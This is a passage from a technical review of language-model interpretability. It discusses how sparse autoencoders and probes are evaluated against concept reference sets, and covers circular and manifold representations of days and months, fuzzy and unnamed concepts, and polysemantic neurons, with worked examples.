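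The most successful "random" baseline is only partly random, because it lets each direction move until its cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8. A direction can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that was originally at right angles to it. Random pairs in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variation that the SAE could reconstruct dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score dropped from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

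On recognising concepts, however, an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70 in one comparison, the same as the trained SAE. This task is the closest to matching against a reference set, because both involve searching a large dictionary for the best feature. The baseline wasn't wholly random, since it still learned when each feature should be active. But when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the activation patterns at random instead of the directions, the score was still 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A sensible control for a WordNet match is to run the same search on both kinds of frozen SAE.

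Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variation in these vectors. The Top-K SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If this holds for language models, an SAE may have a feature for "bird" and none for "sparrowhawk" even if the model represents both. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a rejection of the method.

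### Testing known concepts or discovering new ones

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody specified than at working with known ones. They cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the activation vectors of Gemma 2 9B. In another study, with 500 concepts, prompting and simple probes detected concepts better than SAEs did. One reason is that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original vector. The successes they describe are searches for concepts not specified in advance, such as whatever makes people click on a headline.

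This is a good reason to use a probe rather than an SAE to find out whether a model has information about birds, since a probe is simpler and more sensitive. But a probe can't show whether "bird" is one of the units that an algorithm would pick out without labels. On that question, a feature that matches "bird" in several runs and clearly beats frozen SAEs is hard to dismiss, but a missing match is weaker evidence because it may be due to sparsity, dictionary size or the rarity of the word.

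Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions, so a discovered concept is best treated as a candidate for the reference set. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' SAEs yielded the candidate "the letter near the start", which no one had put on the list. An experimenter could write down this definition, collect new tokens that fit it, and use probes and interventions to test it against "starts with the letter".

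The predicted effect of an intervention has to suit the kind of feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single SAE features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features had the same effect in every context. The effects were more orderly for features tied to facts, such as a city's country, although they usually still varied along several directions. Features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had widely scattered effects, which is reasonable because a copying feature helps produce a different word each time. An experimenter who expects removal to lower the probability of one fixed word would wrongly reject such a feature, and should instead measure the probability of whichever word the prompt calls for.

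## Concepts that do not fit discrete categories

WordNet and similar reference sets list separate concepts, and a word either falls under one or doesn't. Some concepts don't have this form. Temperatures lie on a scale, weekdays form a cycle, "game" has no sharp border, and a model may group things in ways that no human language has a word for. The usual tests can give high scores in all these cases, so a good match with the reference set doesn't show that the model's concepts are discrete.

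### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model arranges the days of the week on a circle. With Monday as day 0, the position of day k is

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

so Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). A linear probe can recognise Monday by checking whether the first number is above 0.8, because Tuesday and Sunday, the closest days, both have 0.62. A similar boundary cuts off each of the other days, so seven linear probes score 100%.

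Now suppose another model has seven unrelated symbols, each with its own direction at right angles to the rest. Seven linear probes score 100% here too. A perfect score therefore can't tell a circle from seven symbols, but other measurements can:

| Measurement | Days on a circle | Seven symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for each day | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions in which the days differ | 2 | 6 |
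| Distance from Monday to Tuesday and to Thursday | 0.87 and 1.95 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Linear probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" | Fails | Succeeds |
| Map to the next day, learned from two examples | Works for the other days | Fails for the other days |
| Point halfway between Monday and Wednesday | In the direction of Tuesday | No closer to Tuesday than to Thursday |

The probe for Monday, Wednesday and Friday fails on the circle because a straight line can only cut off days that are next to each other. A line can produce 44 of the 128 ways to divide the days into two groups, which matches Cover's formula for seven points in a plane.

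The map from each day to the next is a rotation in a plane by about 51 degrees. Two examples determine it completely, so an experimenter can learn it from Monday–Tuesday and Tuesday–Wednesday and test it on the other five steps. If the days were seven separate symbols, these two examples would give no information about the step from Thursday to Friday.

A real model's representations of the days of the week may differ mainly along a circle and slightly in other directions. A probe on all 4,096 units could then use the slight differences to pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The experimenter should restrict the probe to the plane of the circle and report how much of the variation between days that plane accounts for.

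### Circles in trained models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. By their definition, a group of dimensions does not form a single concept if it splits into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as separate directions for dog breeds would be. They measure the second possibility with a mixture index:

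M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here f is the position of an input, E is the average over inputs, and ε is a small number such as 0.1. The index is the largest share of inputs whose value can be made close to zero by a single choice of v and c. For seven equally common symbols it is 6/7, because the projection onto Monday's direction is zero for all other days. For seven points on a circle it is 2/7, because a straight line passes through at most two of them.

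Engels and colleagues searched for candidates without labels by grouping SAE features with similar directions and reconstructing the activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups showed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 on a score that combined both parts of the definition. Many other high-scoring groups had no clear interpretation, so it is uncertain how common such concepts are.

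The researchers also reduced the activation vectors to their first five principal components and trained a circular probe, a linear map from the reduced vectors to the positions on the circle given above. A good fit is weaker evidence of a circular representation than it seems, because seven vectors equally distant from one another span six dimensions, from which a linear map can put them on a circle in any order, even alphabetical. With only five of those dimensions, the map would still account for five sixths of the variation in the target positions on average. An experimenter should therefore refit the probe with the days in a random order, or leave out a day and predict its position.

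Other results from the same study don't depend on a flexible fit. At many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the two largest components already showed the circle before any probe was trained. A circular probe fitted to layer 8 of Mistral had almost no effect when used for edits at layer 6, but a probe restricted to a plane found through the SAE groups changed the answers at layer 6 about as much as at layer 8.

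On prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues moved the day to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the entire vector. When they moved the vector to many points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle is therefore enough for the model to identify the day in the prompt, but because the edits averaged out the rest of the vector, they don't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

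Plain day names form seven separate clusters around a circle, as discrete concepts would. But in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. The model can therefore represent times between the clusters, although Engels and colleagues only plotted these positions and did not test whether the model uses them. An experimenter could test this by asking a question whose answer depends on the hour and checking whether small moves along the circle change the answer.

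### How one model adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. A model that stores months on a circle could instead add six months by rotating the month's vector half a turn.

Distributed alignment search located the inputs and answers in tasks involving weekdays, months, hours and ordinary addition. In all four tasks, the model combined the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. A circle representing the input was present at the token for the day or month, but a circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22–25, well after the calculation had begun.

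They then copied part of the vector from one task to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as when it answers such questions normally. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, and sometimes 114, but never a month. Copying from questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March. The model often had the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. On questions it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied vector produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

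The sums also lie on circles, but the main circles have periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, and on the circle with period 2, all even numbers do. Circles with longer periods help to separate 4 from 14. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles only on ordinary addition, then used them to change the model's answers about days, months and hours. The edits had to be ten times larger than the natural values, which suggests that the circles alone may not fully determine the answer.

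This undermines the inference that a model that represents days in a circle also calculates by rotating that circle. It is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, because moving a day along its circle also changes the number that the model gets from it. The study covers one model and only additions, so other models, or questions like "four months before July", may work differently.

### Why related words form curves

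Nava and Wyart cite earlier work in which words with continuous attributes, such as the season of a month or the location of a city, form circles or maps because of how often the words appear together. The eigenvectors they use to explain hierarchies also explain the circles.

Suppose the co-occurrence of two day names depends only on how many days apart they are. Let the table's entries be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for days one apart, 0.3 for two and 0.2 for three (these numbers are invented). Now give each day the cosine from its position on the circle, so that Monday has 1, Tuesday and Sunday have 0.62, and so on. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives, for Monday,

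1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.62 + 2 × 0.3 × (−0.22) + 2 × 0.2 × (−0.90) = 1.25

which is 1.25 times Monday's own value. The same is true for every other day, so the cosine pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.25. The sine pattern has the same eigenvalue, and together the two patterns place the days on a circle.

Another pattern has the same value for every day, so it doesn't separate them. The remaining four go around the circle two or three times and have smaller eigenvalues, 0.44 and 0.20, each occurring twice. The circle therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation between the days. If every pair of different days had the same entry, all six patterns that separate the days would have equal eigenvalues, and the days would be seven equally distant points, like seven symbols. How much the days look like a circle rather than symbols depends on how much more often neighbouring days appear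 together than other pairs.

A scale with two ends, such as temperature, usually gives an arc. The first pattern rises from one end of the scale to the other, and the second has one sign at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle. We should therefore expect an arc for almost any ordered set of words, so finding one is weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for the quantity they describe.

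### Sparse autoencoders and curves

Curves also occur for quantities that are not words. In 2025, Anthropic reported one for the number of characters in a line of text. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B for several concepts that vary continuously. Days formed a cycle, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface that varied in hue and lightness. The researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds and examine how SAEs represent them.

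It distinguishes three outcomes:

- Capture: a few features together reconstruct the whole manifold, and the same features are active at every point.
- Shattering: different features cover different parts of the manifold and are rarely active together.
- Dilution: many overlapping features cover it, and no small group is enough.

How an SAE represents the circle of days of the week affects any comparison with a reference set. If the SAE splits the circle into one feature per day, each feature matches its day with an F1 of 1, and the experimenter may conclude that the model has seven discrete concepts. If the SAE captures the circle with two features that are active for all seven days at varying strengths, neither feature matches any day well, so the SAE with the more compact representation would get the lower score.

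Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial vectors from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. Top-K SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features per vector. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the manifolds, and with more, they diluted them.

For Llama, the researchers trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and kept those that accounted for over 85% of the variation. They then reconstructed each manifold by adding features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variation. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had diluted the manifolds. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An experimenter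 with a list of individual years would find no single feature that matches 1987 well, although its last digit and decade may both have features.

Most features for days responded mainly to a single day. But the borders between them followed angles in Top-K SAEs and straight lines in ReLU SAEs, so they partly reflect the SAE's design. The forum post *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* reports a related effect in Gemma 2 2B, where features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, separated the days more cleanly than the activation vectors did. Sharp categories among learned features are therefore weak evidence of equally sharp categories in the model.

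To find manifolds without labels, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features that are active together or exclude each other more than their frequencies would explain. They used the Ising model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

where s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, h_i accounts for how common the feature is, and J_ij measures the link between features i and j. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, these links grouped the features much better than the similarity of their directions did. The method also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain measurements are in scientific texts.

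A group found this way is only a candidate for a manifold. Features for seven unrelated symbols would also exclude each other, because a word can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday". So the experimenter also has to check how the features are arranged, for example with the distances or in-between values from the seven-day example.

### Cutting up the curve or extending the set

One defence of discrete concepts is that a curve can be divided into regions. Tuesday and Wednesday are different days even though time is continuous, and a model that represents the days of the week on a circle could likewise treat every point in one part of it as Tuesday. To test this, an experimenter could move an activation vector from Tuesday to Wednesday in small steps and record the activations in later layers. The model has regions if these later activations hardly change for most of the way and then change abruptly,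 but if they change steadily, the regions are only a way of describing the circle.

The output alone is less informative. Bhalla and colleagues found that the probabilities of answers changed smoothly as they moved vectors between days, but mixing two unrelated symbols in varying proportions could have the same effect. A longer move, such as from Monday to Thursday, would help distinguish these explanations. If the days lie on a circle, the answer should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, but if the move only mixes the symbols for Monday and Thursday, there is no reason to expect Tuesday or Wednesday as an answer.

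Another defence is to add scales and circles to the reference set. The set can record that the days of the week form a cycle, that temperatures have an order, and that colours vary in hue and lightness. A circle is a hypothesis that people fix in advance, like an is-a link. The best evidence for a circle would be correct predictions for values left out of the fit, such as the position of October after fitting the other months. The experimenter should compare these predictions with those from a line and from an unordered list. Adding these structures keeps the reference set useful but gives up the assumption that its concepts are discrete.

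A reference set can also include the wrong circle. A circle with a period of 12 describes how Llama stores months, but a set with only that circle would omit the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that the model uses to add months.

### Fuzzy membership

Other concepts resist a discrete set because their borders are unclear. Boleda cites Wittgenstein's example of "game". No set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for something to be a game. Games share only a family resemblance, in which each is similar to some of the others in some respects. A crude table with three attributes shows how this affects the tests:

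| | Rivalry | Amusement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional poker | yes | no | yes |
| Tag | yes | yes | no |
| Solitaire | no | yes | yes |
| Lawsuit | yes | no | no |
| Film | no | yes | no |
| Weather | no | no | yes |

The three games have no attribute in common, so in formal concept analysis the smallest concept that contains all of them is the top one, which also contains lawsuits, films and the weather. A linear probe can still separate the games perfectly by testing for at least two of the three attributes. A lattice can therefore lack a concept that the model represents well, and a probe's perfect accuracy doesn't show that the concept has a definition. The concept can also be graded, since a board game with dice has all three attributes and lies further from the probe's boundary than tag does.

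Grammar has unclear cases too. In "the frightened child", "frightened" could be a verb form, meaning that something frightened the child, or an adjective like "sad". The Penn Treebank, a collection of texts labelled with parts of speech, allows several labels for such words. Its makers wrote that the right label sometimes "simply cannot be decided", even with explicit criteria. Number agreement can also depend on meaning, since both "a group of students is" and "a group of students are" are acceptable.

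An experimenter can study these cases by having many people label each sentence and comparing their votes with a probe's readings. If sentences with split votes lie between the clear verbs and the clear adjectives, membership is graded in the model as well. If each of them lies in one cluster or the other, the model makes a sharper distinction than people do. This test requires a separate vector for each sentence, because averaging can hide the difference. If "frightened" has a reading of +1 in half of its sentences and −1 in the other half, its average is 0, the same as for a word that is always in the middle.

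Where the votes are split, a probe's errors may come from labels that are too clear-cut. This may partly explain the weaker attribute scores on events and cognition.

Some concepts are fuzzier than others, so one example can't show whether word meanings in general fit discrete categories. Boleda points out that the animal and computer senses of "mouse" are clearly distinct, although the senses of many other words are not, and that "five" is a crisper concept than "fast". A reference set can use ratings for fuzzy concepts and yes-or-no labels for crisp ones.

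### Concepts without a human name

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that machines have concepts humans have no words for, and Zhang and colleagues take up this argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, which is broad enough to include these unnamed concepts.

Many unnamed concepts are easy to describe, such as the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Zhang and colleagues found others by combining SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting. Both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete". English has no common word for exactly this group, but a programmer would recognise it as ways of editing a list. Other combinations had no apparent meaning, even when their features were active together 18 times as often as expected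 by chance.

It is harder to show that a concept has no good description. For the SAE feature closest to the letter "b", Zhang and colleagues found a rule that scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A small test can hide how many tokens a rule wrongly includes. For example, a rule that finds 90 of 100 members and wrongly accepts 1% of other tokens has an F1 of 0.94 if the test includes 100 other tokens, but 0.62 if it includes 10,000. A description should therefore be tested on the full range of inputs before it is accepted, and the failure of the first few descriptions doesn't show that no good one exists.

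The case for an unnamed concept is strongest when a feature recurs across training runs and has a predictable effect on the output, but people who see many examples can't describe it well enough to classify new ones. If people can learn to classify new examples correctly without being able to state a rule, the concept merely lacks a name and could go into the reference set as a collection of examples.

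### One unfamiliar rule or several concepts

A unit that responds to several items in a reference set may look mixed only because the set lacks the right concept. Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that neurons which seem to respond to unrelated things often detect a single coherent pattern.

One neuron that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". June is the sixth month, so all three add a number ending in 7 to a number ending in 6, and one rule based on last digits covers them. To an experimenter with a list of hours and months, the neuron would look like a mixture. Feucht and colleagues found 28 such neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Switching them off lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons in that layer only lowered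 it to 86%.

A neuron that seems to mix concepts can also be following a simple rule that the reference set leaves out. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2 that detect particular words. About 67% of them responded to a word regardless of its sense, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks looks mixed when compared with a list of senses, but it may just detect the word "bank". A probe on neurons that ignore sense identified the right sense 42% of the time, about chance, compared with 91% for sense-selective neurons and 69% for random ones.

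Interventions in the same study provide less clear evidence. Switching off neurons selective for one sense raised a measure of prediction error by 2.62 for that sense and by 0.10 for the other. Switching off neurons selective for the other sense raised it by only 0.55 for their own sense, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 0.64. Only the 2.62 increase is clearly distinguishable from the random changes.

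Some mixed units have no hidden rule. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which apparently have no feature in common. An experimenter can test any proposed rule, such as "smooth, curved outlines", by collecting things that fit the rule but are neither cats nor cars, along with cats and cars that don't fit it. If the neuron responds to the first group and not the second, the rule is probably right. If it still responds only to cats and cars, a list of separate concepts describes it better, and adding a special clause to the rule for each exception would just turn the rule into such a list.

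How strongly a unit activates can be further evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept also respond to others, but often at different strengths with little overlap. This suggests that a neuron can carry several concepts that later layers could tell apart. But the same pattern could appear if the neuron follows a single scale, such as temperature, and is weakly active for "cool", more active for "warm" and most active for "boiling". An experimenter could test "hot", which should then fall between "warm" and "boiling". If the neuron has separate ranges for unrelated concepts, such as cats and taxes, there is no reason to expect anything to fall predictably between them.
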